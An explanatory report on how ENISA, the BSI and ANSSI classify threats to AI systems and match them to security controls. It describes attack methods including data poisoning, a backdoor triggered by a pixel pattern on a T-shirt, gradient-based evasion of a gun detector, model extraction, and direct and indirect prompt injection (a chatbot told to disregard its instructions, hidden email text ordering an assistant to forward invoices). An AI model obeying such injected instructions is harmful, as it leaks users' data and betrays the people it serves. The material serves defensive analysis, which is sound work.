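# European cybersecurity agency frameworks for AI: ENISA, BSI, ANSSI and their US-origin counterparts

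## Who publishes these frameworks, and what do they cover?

Attackers can target an AI system as they would any other software, through stolen passwords or unpatched servers. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, write an input that makes a working model fail, or copy a model by asking it enough questions. Since 2020, European cybersecurity agencies have published guidance on these weaknesses: lists of threats and protective measures, criteria for auditors, and designs for building a system safely. The main documents come from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national agencies of Germany (BSI) and France (ANSSI).

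### The agencies, and whether anyone has to listen

The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The agency contributes to EU policy, helps build certification schemes for digital products and services, and works with member states. National authorities, not ENISA, supervise companies.

The BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik) is the German federal government's cybersecurity authority. Since 2021 it has had an office in Saarbrücken with two AI units, one for the security of AI and one for evaluation methods and consumer protection. The office had about 30 staff, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a BSI talk on international cooperation. ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) is the BSI's French counterpart and belongs to the prime minister's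 services. It promotes a "risk-based approach" on *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a web page that lists its publications on the subject. An organisation following this approach first works out what could go wrong and how badly, then decides how much protection it needs.

Almost nothing the three agencies have published on AI is binding. ENISA's first report on the subject, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), carries a legal notice limiting it to "information purposes only", and the agency's newest paper, from July (ENISA, 2026), carries much the same notice. The BSI's *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024) does not claim that its catalogue of risks is complete, and tells each organisation to carry out its own risk analysis.

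Guidance can still become binding when customers require it. In 2021 the BSI published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services that an independent auditor can check a provider against. A provider can ignore the catalogue until a customer asks for the auditor's report. If a public body requires that report in a tender, meeting the criteria becomes a condition of the contract.

Legislation has also prompted work on frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with cybersecurity among the requirements for high-risk systems. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) recounts that the technical standards looked unlikely to be ready in time, and that the Commission asked ENISA to help identify existing good practice. Germany's bill to implement the Act goes further than guidance. Under the bill, the BSI and the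 Bundesnetzagentur (the federal network regulator) would together write binding requirements for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, according to the BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), a statement to a Bundestag committee in March. Formal standards have begun to appear too, including EN 304 223 from ETSI, a European standards body, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. Such a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it.

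The agencies also share people and projects. Christian Berghoff of the BSI sat on the working group that supported ENISA's 2020 report, as did Nineta Polemi and Isabel Praça, who later wrote ENISA's 2023 framework. The BSI also took part in ANSSI's 2025 risk analysis. Agreement between the three agencies is therefore probably some evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

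### Three meanings of "AI cybersecurity"

In 2020, ENISA distinguished three activities involving AI and cybersecurity. "Cybersecurity for AI" means protecting an AI system, including its data and the computers it runs on. "AI to support cybersecurity" means giving defenders better tools, such as automated malware analysis or smarter email scanning. "Malicious use of AI" means attackers using AI to write malware, run farms of fake social media accounts or crack passwords.

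Cybersecurity for AI is the subject here. The other two come in only where the agencies' own priorities have moved towards them.

The ENISA Advisory Group (2025) still used this division five years later. ANSSI distinguishes the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI and cybersecurity in the face of AI, and Kühn sorts the BSI's technical work under almost the same headings. ENISA's categories overlap, however, because it also put attacks that subvert AI systems under malicious use. A criminal who uses one model to generate inputs that fool another therefore belongs in two of them. ANSSI's wording avoids most of this overlap because its last category covers only what AI offers to attackers.

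Agencies have since shifted their attention. In July 2026 ENISA wrote mainly about attackers who use the most advanced models to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software faster than organisations can fix them. It listed poisoned models as one of the threats that service providers should prepare for. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, also opens with the most advanced models and their effect on cybersecurity in general.

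### Assets, threats and risks

The agencies took their basic vocabulary from general information security. An asset is anything of value that needs protection; ENISA counts people and processes as well as data and models. A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, whether deliberate or accidental, such as a thief who wants a training dataset or an employee who might corrupt it by mistake. A vulnerability is a weakness in the asset that a threat can exploit.

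ENISA defines risk using the wording of ISO 27005, a widely used risk management standard, under which risks emerge when "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk.

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions from the appointments database. The database is an asset. A stranger who wants to know which of his neighbours sees a psychiatrist is a threat. The vulnerability is that the chatbot can read every patient's record, no matter who is asking. Restricting the chatbot to the logged-in patient's records is a control, and it lowers the risk even though the threat remains.

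Controls rarely bring a risk down to zero. Alt and colleagues warn that some risks stem from the way generative models work, so that a developer could remove them only by limiting what the model does. Polemi and Praça accordingly treat the choice of controls as a matter of cost and benefit, in which somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. (They are looser with the terms themselves. Their list of threat types runs through adversarial, accidental and environmental threats and then adds "vulnerability", which they define, correctly, as a weakness.)

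Security specialists usually describe harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, as when the stranger reads the neighbour's appointments. Integrity fails when someone alters data or results without permission, such as by moving an operation to another day. Availability fails when the system is down when people need it. ENISA adds further properties for AI, such as robustness, safety and explainability, but traces damage to them back to the basic three. In its scheme, an attack that harms availability and integrity may also harm robustness.

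Integrity is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software, where losing it usually means that someone changed a file or a record. An attacker can make an AI system give a badly wrong answer by changing only the input, leaving every stored file unchanged.

### The attacks

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, without altering the model itself, so that it gives a wrong or forbidden output. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier mistake it for a different sign. With a language model, the change may be as small as typing "$" for "S", one of the substitutions that Alt and colleagues list, so that a filter fails to recognise a banned word.

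A *poisoning attack* comes earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. Developers of large models collect much of their text automatically from public websites. Anyone who can edit one of those sites shortly before the collection program visits it can plant a falsehood that the model may learn.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a spam filter might sort mail correctly for months but let through every message containing one particular odd word. Ordinary tests miss this because testers have no reason to try that word. Poisoning is a common way to install a backdoor, and Alt and colleagues consider testing for such hidden behaviour a significant unsolved problem.

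In *privacy and extraction attacks*, the attacker queries a model to recover its training data, its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or a working copy of it. Alt and colleagues describe someone who sends a large model many texts to summarise, trains a small model on the answers and sells the result cheaply. Membership inference, a subtler attack, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients in a cancer ward, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The term "privacy" is slightly misleading, as the BSI concedes, because the data may also be a company's trade secrets.

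*Prompt injection* affects language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and print them, and the chatbot reveals the shop's confidential discount rules.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant can send mail, it may well forward them. The attack requires no mistake by the worker and no account on her system.

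These categories overlap because some describe the attacker's method and others the goal. Alt and colleagues classify prompt injection as evasion because both work through the input. But they also report that attackers frequently use indirect prompt injection to obtain other people's chat histories, which is extraction if classified by result. The same incident can therefore appear under different headings in different agencies' lists, and the US-origin lists from NIST, MITRE and OWASP group attacks in yet other ways.

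### The documents

The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* traces the sequence of ENISA's reports. The agency listed threats in 2020 and matched machine learning threats with controls in 2021. In 2023 it published a framework that treats AI security as part of an organisation's general security. It also published two case studies that year, on medical imaging and on forecasting electricity demand.

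The BSI added a paper on generative AI to its audit criteria in 2023. ANSSI published a guide to the architecture of generative AI systems in 2024, then led an international risk analysis for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Much of the recent work is joint. The British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, led work on guidelines for secure development in 2023, and the BSI took part. In 2025 the BSI and ANSSI published design principles based on zero trust, which requires a check on every access request. The G7's cybersecurity working group has since produced a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of a product's components.

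| Date | Publisher | Document | Type | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | ENISA | *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* | Taxonomy | Public bodies, industry, AI and security specialists |
| 2021 | BSI | AIC4 | Audit criteria | Cloud providers, their auditors and customers |
| 2021 | ENISA | *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* | Taxonomy and control list | Organisations that use machine learning |
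| May 2023, revised Jan 2025 | BSI (Alt and colleagues) | *Generative AI Models* | Risk analysis and control list | Companies and authorities considering generative AI |
| June 2023 | ENISA (Polemi and Praça) | *Multilayer Framework* | Good-practice framework | National authorities, AI developers and operators |
| June 2023 | ENISA | Two sector case studies | Risk analysis and control list | Health and energy sectors |
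| 2023 | NCSC and CISA, with partners | Guidelines for secure AI development | Control list | AI providers |
| 2024 | ANSSI | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* | Architecture guide | Organisations deploying generative AI |
| Feb 2025 | ANSSI, with partners | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | Risk analysis | Organisations that build or adopt AI |
| Aug 2025 | BSI and ANSSI | *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* | Architecture guide | System architects, operators, authorities |
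| May 2026 | G7 working group | *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* | Component inventory | AI suppliers and their customers |
| July 2026 | ENISA | *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* | Recommendations | National authorities, policymakers, defenders, service providers |

ANSSI lists its risk analysis on its website under February 2024, which is a year too early. The BSI has revised its generative AI paper twice. It added image and video generators in January 2025 and merged or rearranged some of the risks, so a risk number quoted from an older edition may now refer to a different risk.

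## How does ENISA's 2020 threat landscape map the threats to AI?

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* is a threat landscape, a survey of what could harm a given kind of system, such as an attack, a mistake or a flood. The agency publishes one every year for cybersecurity in general and applied the same method to AI. ENISA first describes how organisations build and run an AI system, then lists everything in it that needs protection and identifies what could go wrong with each item. The agency meant the result as a baseline. In its press release, ENISA expected policymakers, standards bodies and technical experts assessing the risks of particular systems to use the report, and it promised controls for the following year.

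A temporary group of outside experts advised ENISA on the threat landscape. The call for applicants, ENISA's *Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), limited this "ad hoc working group" to 15 members and an initial term of one year, with ENISA staff as chair. The agency inducted the group on 10 June 2020, about six months before publication, according to MLex's *Enisa inducts AI cybersecurity working group* (2020). Its members came from companies such as Airbus, AXA and Mastercard, from universities, and from public bodies including Italy's data protection authority and the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies. Europol and ETSI were among the observers.

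### Twelve phases, from business goal to business understanding

ENISA's model of the AI lifecycle has twelve phases. To illustrate them, suppose a railway station wants cameras that raise an alarm when anyone other than a police officer walks in with a gun.

In *business goal definition*, the station decides what question the system must answer and how it will measure success. *Data ingestion* brings in the footage, as a continuous stream or in batches. During *data exploration*, analysts identify what kind of data they have and what is missing. In *data pre-processing*, they clean the images, convert them to numbers and attach labels such as "policeman". They may also add rotated or blurred copies to make the data more varied. *Feature selection* then discards the parts of the data that contribute little, although with images this often happens while developers build the model.

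In *model selection*, developers choose a type of model and a way of training it. *Model training* adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. *Model tuning* adjusts the hyperparameters, which are settings the model cannot learn from the data, such as how many images it processes between adjustments. In *transfer learning*, developers take a model somebody else trained and train it further on their own data, which helps when they have few images.

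*Model deployment* connects the finished model to the live cameras. *Model maintenance* means watching for changes that make it less accurate, such as dirt slowly building up on a lens, and retraining it when needed. In *business understanding*, the station works out whether the system is worth having.

The order is only approximate. Transfer learning is ninth and training is seventh, for example, although transfer learning usually supplies the starting point for training. ENISA acknowledges that tuning and transfer learning are often just part of training, but separates them so that each gets some attention. Business understanding comes last but includes an estimate that the organisation should make before deployment.

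None of the twelve phases in ENISA's lifecycle model covers retirement, although ENISA mentions disposal when it introduces system lifecycles in general. A security team working through the phases would therefore never reach the question of who deletes the station's old footage and discarded models.

### Six categories of assets

ENISA identified the most relevant assets in each phase of the AI lifecycle, about 70 in all, and sorted them into six categories. Knowing an asset's phase makes it easier to assign the asset to an owner, who can then take responsibility for protecting it.

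*Data* covers the raw footage and everything the station makes from it. ENISA lists training, validation and test data separately. This distinction is useful because developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, so an attacker who corrupts only those images can end training far too early.

*Model* includes the trained model, its parameters and hyperparameters, and the algorithms that produced it. *Actors* are people and companies, such as data scientists, data brokers, cloud providers and end users. *Processes* are activities such as collecting and labelling data. *Environment/tools* means the underlying hardware and software, such as processors, networks and programming libraries. *Artefacts*, the loosest category, includes access control lists (which record who may open which file), data governance policies, test cases, the model's architecture and the business model.

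ENISA counts a cloud provider as an asset. The station depends on the provider and loses its system if the provider fails. The provider can also be a source of threats, such as swapping the station's model for one with a backdoor. Asset categories can also overlap. A single picture of a police officer can belong to the raw data, the labelled data and the training data, which are three different assets. ENISA called its asset list an ongoing task that would need time to mature.

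### Threat actors and the five-step method

Most of the threat actors ENISA lists appear in any cybersecurity report. Cybercriminals want money, and might attack a chatbot to steal credit card details or hold a warehouse's AI system to ransom. State-sponsored attackers look for weaknesses they can use to spy or to harm another country. Terrorists might turn driverless cars into weapons. Hacktivists, who attack for a cause, might break into an AI system to publicise its dangers. ENISA also lists competitors and "script kiddies", who are unskilled attackers running programs written by others.

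Company insiders are the most difficult group because some of them mean no harm, yet their accidents can damage a dataset as badly as deliberate sabotage.

To find the threats, ENISA used a form of threat modelling, a structured way of asking what could go wrong with a system. Its method has five steps:

1. *Objectives identification:* decide which security properties the system should have.
2. *Survey:* map the system, its components and its links to other systems.
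3. *Asset identification:* pick out the assets that most need protection.
4. *Threat identification:* find the threats that would stop those assets from meeting the objectives.
5. *Vulnerability identification:* determine, usually from known attacks, whether the system is open to those threats.

The lifecycle serves as the survey, and the third step produces the asset list. In the fourth step, ENISA looked for ways each asset or group of assets could fail. For the station's labelled images, for instance, an analyst would ask what happens if someone changes the labels, deletes some of the images or adds false ones. ENISA lists all three as threats. It largely left the fifth step undone.

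### Eight categories of threat

The threats fall into eight categories, which ENISA took from its existing taxonomy for cybersecurity in general.

| Category | Definition | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity/abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy a target | An attacker slips false data into the training set | 39 |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over someone else's communications without consent | A thief copies data on its way to storage | 5 |
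| Physical attacks | Destroying, disabling, stealing or gaining unauthorised access to physical assets | An intruder dismantles the servers that run the system | 5 |
| Unintentional damage | Harm caused by actions that nobody meant to be harmful | A developer misconfigures the system and exposes its data | 19 |
| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that works only partly or not at all | The system lacks the computing power to respond in time | 15 |
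| Outages | Unexpected interruptions, or a drop below the required quality | The network goes down and delays the system's decisions | 2 |
| Disasters | Sudden accidents or natural catastrophes | A flood destroys a data centre | 2 |
| Legal | Legal action by third parties to prohibit something or obtain compensation | A data supplier turns out to have ignored data protection law | 9 |

Most of the attacks specific to AI fall in the first category, which lists evasion, poisoning and backdoors alongside ordinary sabotage and attempts to overload a server. Readers therefore need to look past the eight headings to the individual entries to find the threats specific to AI, and the entries' names are not always helpful. Membership inference, for example, comes under "Elevation-of-Privilege", a term that security specialists normally use for gaining access rights one should not have.

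ENISA counts 74 threats, but its table has 96 entries under 72 different names, because 21 of the names appear in two or three categories. ENISA explains the repetition by saying that some threats can be either deliberate or accidental. "Scarce data", for example, can harm a model whether an adversary withholds data on purpose or the organisation has not collected enough.

The repetition is less convincing elsewhere. "Label manipulation or weak labelling" appears as an attack, as unintentional damage and as a malfunction. The malfunction entry even repeats, word for word, the attack entry's discussion of what adversaries know about the target model. The table lists harm to availability and integrity for the attack, only to availability for the accident, and to confidentiality and integrity for the malfunction. It is hard to see why a labelling malfunction would harm confidentiality, or why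 an accidental wrong label would leave integrity intact. These look like editing mistakes, but they matter to anyone who copies the table into a risk assessment.

Some entries, such as weak encryption and missing documentation, are vulnerabilities rather than threats in ENISA's own terminology. Few of the "legal" entries involve legal action. One is vendor lock-in (dependence on a single supplier with no realistic alternative), which ENISA concedes may not be a cybersecurity threat.

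### Deriving effects on safety, robustness and the rest

Each entry states which of the three basic properties the threat may harm: confidentiality, integrity or availability. ENISA then gives rules for working out the effects on ten further properties. Some are familiar from general security, such as non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. Others, such as explainability, come from a checklist for trustworthy AI by an expert group that advised the European Commission.

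| Property that may suffer | When the threat affects |
|---|---|
| Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability | integrity |
| Authorisation | confidentiality and integrity |
| Robustness | availability and integrity |
| Trustworthiness | confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Safety | integrity or availability |
| Transparency, explainability, personal data protection | confidentiality, integrity or availability |

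ENISA reasons that accountability depends on integrity because nobody can reliably trace an action to its author if the records may be false. Safety depends on integrity and availability because losing either can stop the system from operating properly. ENISA also explains how personal data protection can fail. Combining several datasets about one person can expose private facts, poor or biased data can lead a system to wrongly refuse someone a service, and an outage can cut people off from their own data.

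ENISA probably meant the "and" in this rule loosely, so that a loss of either integrity or availability can affect robustness. Read strictly, the rule requires both, which would be strange because a model that gives wrong answers after tampering is hardly robust, even if it remains available. ENISA also says that trustworthiness may suffer because a system is working with corrupted data *or* performing badly, which suggests that one kind of damage is enough.

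Under the loose reading, however, any threat to integrity would affect all ten properties, because integrity appears in every rule. The rules would then no longer help an analyst distinguish between such threats.

The result for confidentiality is odder. Under the rules, transparency and explainability may suffer if a thief copies the model's parameters, though a leak would, if anything, make the model easier to inspect. Since every rule is worded only in terms of what "may" be affected, it makes sense to use the rules as a list of questions to ask about each threat.

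### One entry in full: the backdoor in the surveillance camera

ENISA illustrates "Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets" with a surveillance camera much like the station's. The attacker adds an image with a particular pattern of pixels to the training data and labels it "policeman". After the developers train the classifier and connect it to the camera, the attacker walks past holding a gun and wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and no alarm sounds.

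The entry belongs to nefarious activity/abuse, since somebody planted the image on purpose, and its affected asset is data. That is correct when the attack happens, but by the time the gunman arrives, the backdoor is in the model and deleting the image no longer removes it. A team that searched the table for threats to its model would miss this entry.

The potential impact is a loss of integrity. Availability is unharmed because the camera keeps running and still classifies other people correctly, and confidentiality is unharmed because the attacker learns nothing.

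ENISA's asset list assigns training data to the lifecycle stages of model selection, model training and transfer learning. It assigns labelled data to pre-processing, where someone attaches the word "policeman" to the picture. The damage appears only after deployment, but pre-processing is probably the best stage to catch the attack, because a person looking at the image could notice that it shows no police officer.

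On a strict reading of the rules, losing integrity may affect seven further properties: authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability, safety, transparency, explainability and personal data protection. The loose reading adds authorisation, robustness and trustworthiness. Safety clearly applies here because there is an armed man in the station. Explainability also makes sense, because an operator who asks why no alarm sounded will be told that the system classified the man as a policeman. Personal data protection is harder to justify, because the person misclassified is the attacker, who benefits from the mistake.

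The table has no column for the threat actor. Either a dishonest employee or a data broker who sells the station its pictures could plant the image, and the precautions against the two would differ. ENISA describes both elsewhere but leaves the reader to make the connection.

The threat landscape also splits backdoors across several entries. One covers models an organisation obtains from a third party, another covers a cloud provider replacing a model, and a third mentions backdoors in software libraries. The station would need to read all of them to see how a backdoor could reach its cameras.

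### What ENISA left for later

ENISA called the landscape a "first effort" at a baseline and was fairly open about its limits, though several of them are in footnotes.

In one footnote, ENISA assumes that the sources of an AI system's data are already secure. It does not explain the assumption, which fits badly with a list that includes compromised data brokers. A likely reason is that ENISA covers the security of those sources in other publications. The agency says this report only touches on threats to cloud services, communication networks and the sensors that feed AI systems, and tells readers to use its other threat landscapes alongside it. A station that used only this report would have little guidance on someone breaking into its cameras.

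ENISA does not rank the threats or the actors by likelihood. Its table lists earthquakes alongside poisoned datasets and doesn't show which to spend money on first. This falls short of ENISA's own description of threat modelling, which includes setting priorities. ENISA's reason is that the landscape had to apply to every sector, and a threat that hardly matters to a music service may be serious for a hospital. The argument is sound, but it leaves readers to set priorities themselves, which is the hardest part of the work. ENISA expected later studies to do this sector by sector. One of them is *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, which ENISA wrote with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends that carmakers assess the risks continuously.

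The landscape omits vulnerability identification, the fifth step, for the same reason. Whether a system is open to a particular attack depends on how it was built and where it is used. But this is a large omission, since ENISA's own definition of risk includes vulnerabilities. The station can learn from the landscape that backdoors exist, but not whether its own cameras are at risk. ENISA seems to have planned more than it delivered, since its objectives for the work included a list of vulnerabilities.

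Outside advisers were still asking for help with these steps five years later. Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, asked the agency for a risk management toolbox, a simpler worksheet for small firms, and a process for reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems. They also wanted standardised names and taxonomies across the EU.

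ENISA drew its evidence from specifications, white papers and academic literature. It states that it did not try to evaluate the assumptions in those sources, and that the working group provided "feedback, insight and validation". ENISA did not attack any systems or collect statistics on incidents. This was reasonable for a first map of a young field, since there were few incidents to count, but an entry in the table shows only that experts thought the threat worth listing. ENISA says that malicious attacks had already occurred, but two of its three references for this are about attacks that researchers carried out to show they were possible, involving altered road signs and medical image classifiers.

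The last limit is that ENISA built the lifecycle around machine learning, because most AI systems in use relied on it, and left other branches of AI to future work. Even within machine learning, it focused mainly on classification models. It uses "adversarial examples" for the inputs in evasion attacks and defines them by changes "imperceptible to the human eye". This definition excludes ENISA's own example of graffiti on road signs, which drivers can see, and indirect prompt injection, which no other entry in the table describes.

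## How did ENISA link threats to security controls in 2021?

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) covers much of what the threat landscape left out. For each threat, ENISA lists vulnerabilities that could allow it and at least one control for each vulnerability. For example, if a hospital's developers copy real patient records onto an unprotected test server, the threat is data disclosure and the vulnerability is the unprotected data. The control is to protect the test server as well as the live one, or to remove sensitive details before copying the records.

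### The literature behind the list

ENISA collected and analysed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. It first used them to classify machine learning algorithms, and interviewed its working group about the draft classification. It then started from the threats it had identified in 2020, added others from the security literature, and looked for the vulnerabilities behind each one. Finally, it drew controls from research papers and general security standards, and the working group reviewed these too.

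ENISA describes its literature review as systematic but does not give its search terms or its reasons for excluding documents. Systematic reviews usually publish both so that others can repeat the search. ENISA's 232 references include standard academic papers, a forum post about overfitting and a TechCrunch article about bias. The TechCrunch article is one of only two sources for the control on keeping models unbiased.

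ENISA's coverage is also uneven, with 53 references for evasion, 27 for poisoning and four for compromised software components. The counts probably reflect what academics like to study more than what attackers do.

### Sorting the algorithms

ENISA selected 40 of the most commonly used algorithms (its annex lists 42) and sorted them by task, data type and learning paradigm.

ENISA calls the task the main domain and lists three: computer vision, language and speech processing, and "classic data science". The task largely determines the data type. Computer vision uses images and video, while language and speech processing uses text and time series (measurements ordered by time). Classic data science mostly uses structured data, such as a table of customer records.

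The learning paradigm is how the algorithm learns:

- *Supervised learning* uses examples with the right answers attached. It covers classification (is this a cat or a dog?) and regression, which predicts a number such as the price of a house.
- *Unsupervised learning* looks for patterns in data without labels. It can group similar items together, or reduce the number of variables.
- *Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error, with rewards for good actions.

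ENISA also records whether a person can understand an algorithm's decisions. A fully explainable algorithm lets the user see which features matter overall and why a given input led to its output. Decision trees are fully explainable, but most neural networks that recognise images are not. The last column shows whether the algorithm gives a probability with its answer. ENISA calls this probability "accuracy", which is misleading because a classifier can assign a 95% probability to a wrong answer, such as labelling a dog as a cat.

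Some placements are surprising. For example, ENISA files GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, under classification, although it describes the model as producing human-like text. The label is technically defensible because the model repeatedly chooses the next piece of text from a fixed list, but it wouldn't alert a security team that the model might follow instructions hidden in a document.

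The classification does little to link threats to controls, although ENISA intended it to. ENISA ties only one threat, label corruption, to a particular learning paradigm, and concludes that its controls can apply to all algorithms. The classification becomes useful when a team has chosen a control and needs a technique to implement it, because some techniques work only on certain algorithms. ENISA marks its references by data type and learning paradigm, so a team with an image classifier can look for papers on image classifiers.

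ENISA points out that there are more papers on supervised learning than on any other type of machine learning. A team using a clustering algorithm may therefore find few published attacks on it, but this is only weak evidence that the algorithm is secure.

### Six threats and seven sub-threats

ENISA places each threat in a ten-stage lifecycle: data collection, cleaning, pre-processing, model design, training, testing, optimisation, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. It drops the business stages of the 2020 lifecycle. Monitoring seems to cover the whole time the model is in use.

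| Threat | Definition | Sub-threats | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker finds small changes to an input that greatly change the output | Adversarial examples made with full or partial knowledge of the model | Monitoring |
| Oracle | The attacker sends carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to learn about the model or its training data | None | Monitoring |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters data or the model to push its behaviour in a chosen direction | Label modification | All except testing and evaluation |
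| Model or data disclosure | Information about the model or its data leaks | Data disclosure; model disclosure | All |
| Compromise of components | Someone compromises a component or development tool, such as an open-source library | None | All |
| Failure or malfunction | The application fails or becomes unavailable | Human error; denial of service through unsuitable inputs; unreported security incidents | Deployment and monitoring, but all stages for human error and unreported incidents |

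In label modification, the attacker corrupts the answers attached to the training data, for example by marking pictures of dogs as cats. Data disclosure can happen without an attack, because the company that trains a model often needs to see data belonging to someone else. Model disclosure is a leak of the model's internals, such as its parameters. Human error includes using the application for a purpose its developers did not foresee.

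An unsuitable input may be in the wrong format, or it may be a "sponge example", which an attacker designs to make the model compute for a very long time. The unreported incident is an odd sub-threat because the application itself hasn't failed when a project team hides a break-in from the security department, although hiding it makes the damage worse.

Oracle attacks and disclosure overlap because both can expose training data to an outsider. ENISA says in a footnote that it could have made oracle attacks a sub-threat of disclosure but separated them to cover each adequately.

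### What happened to the 74 threats

ENISA grouped threats mainly by cause in 2020 and mainly by what happens to the model in 2021. Three separate entries from 2020, "adversarial examples", "misclassification based on adversarial examples" and "transferability of adversarial attacks", now fit under evasion. Membership inference moves from "Elevation-of-Privilege" to oracle attacks, where readers are more likely to find it. Most of the scattered entries on backdoors now fall under poisoning, though a backdoor in a software library still belongs under compromised components.

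Other entries that ENISA had listed as threats are now vulnerabilities. Missing documentation makes human error more likely, while bias and breaches of regulations come under failure or malfunction.

The 2021 list no longer includes floods, stolen hardware and network outages as separate threats. ENISA says it did not analyse threats to supporting infrastructure, but its own example of a failure is an application that keeps going down because an outside company hosts it badly. ENISA also says all the new threats relate to the 2020 landscape but provides no table matching the old entries to the new. An organisation that built its risk register on the 2020 list would have to do the conversion itself, partly by guesswork.

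### The 37 controls

ENISA divides its controls into three groups. The 11 *organisational* controls bring machine learning under rules the organisation should already have. They include keeping an inventory of assets, documenting projects and limiting each person's access to what their role requires. The ten *technical* controls include checking software components for known flaws, verifying data sources and protecting test environments. The 16 controls *specific to machine learning* include training on adversarial examples and checking a finished model for poisoning.

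The boundaries between the categories of controls are loose. Risk analysis counts as technical, and security training for staff counts as specific to machine learning because it should cover attacks on models.

For the first two groups, ENISA drew mainly on ISO 27001 and 27002, the international standards for managing information security, and on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards institute. The executive summary cites a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework, but the annex cites SP 800-53 throughout. ENISA deliberately included these ordinary controls because a model with excellent defences against evasion is still insecure if anyone can log in and replace it. ENISA lists poor management of access rights as a vulnerability under five threats and sub-threats, and recommends the same control each time.

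The controls specific to machine learning come mostly from research papers, and ENISA gives little instruction on how to implement them. It names techniques from the literature for ten of the 16. It relies on the general standards for three others, gives only references for two, and gives nothing for the control on making the model resilient to the environment in which it will operate.

ENISA also marks the lifecycle stages at which each control applies. It marks all ten stages for 22 of the 37 controls, including every organisational control. That is defensible for access rights, which matter throughout the lifecycle, but it gives a project manager little help in deciding what to do at a given stage.

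### Evasion, from threat to control

The chain for evasion is the most detailed example of the method. The last two rows belong to the sub-threat where the attacker knows something about the model's internals.

| Vulnerability | Control | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detects abnormal inputs | Use tools that detect adversarial examples | Design, training, monitoring |
| Nothing detects abnormal inputs | Include the application in incident detection and response | All |
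| The design takes too little account of evasion | Choose a more resilient model design | Design |
| The team has not considered possible attacks | Include machine learning in security awareness training | All |
| The model's training did not cover adversarial attacks | Add adversarial examples to the training data | Collection, cleaning, pre-processing |
| The model is widely known, so an attacker can study it | Use a model to which attacks transfer less easily | Design |
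| The model is widely known, so an attacker can study it | Assess how exposed the model is | All |
| The attacker fully controls the inputs and can collect the matching outputs | Modify inputs before the model processes them | Pre-processing, monitoring |
| Too much information about the model is available | Reduce the available information | All |
| The outputs reveal too much about the model | Reduce the information the model gives | Monitoring |

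At the railway station whose cameras look for guns, a man wants to cover his gun with patterned tape so that the classifier labels it an umbrella. If the station uses a popular model from the internet, he can download the same one and calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the answer. He can then work out which pixels to make lighter or darker. Assessing the model's exposure therefore belongs in the chain.

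If he can't get the station's model, he can train a substitute on similar data, design a pattern that fools the substitute and hope it also fools the original. Adversarial examples transfer between some families of algorithms more readily than others, so the station can choose a family that resists such transfer. It has to choose at the design stage, because changing the type of model later means starting again.

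He may also be able to test his tape against the real system. If it outputs "gun, 61%", he can adjust the pattern and watch the number fall. ENISA suggests giving users only the predicted class, but warns that very little information is often enough to mount an attack and that an attacker may get around this control by sending more queries.

The remaining controls are meant to make the tape fail. The station can add random noise to each picture, which may disturb a carefully calculated pattern. It can also add correctly labelled pictures of guns with such tape to the training data, or attach a second, smaller neural network trained to recognise manipulated pictures. A more resilient design might use defensive distillation, in which developers train a network on another network's output probabilities to make its answers less sensitive to small changes.

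ENISA places adversarial examples only in the three data stages, which is doubtful because it implies that a team could prepare them all in advance. In the method that NIST (2025) describes, developers repeatedly generate new examples during training, aimed at the current state of the model. A team that followed ENISA's stages literally would probably get a weaker defence.

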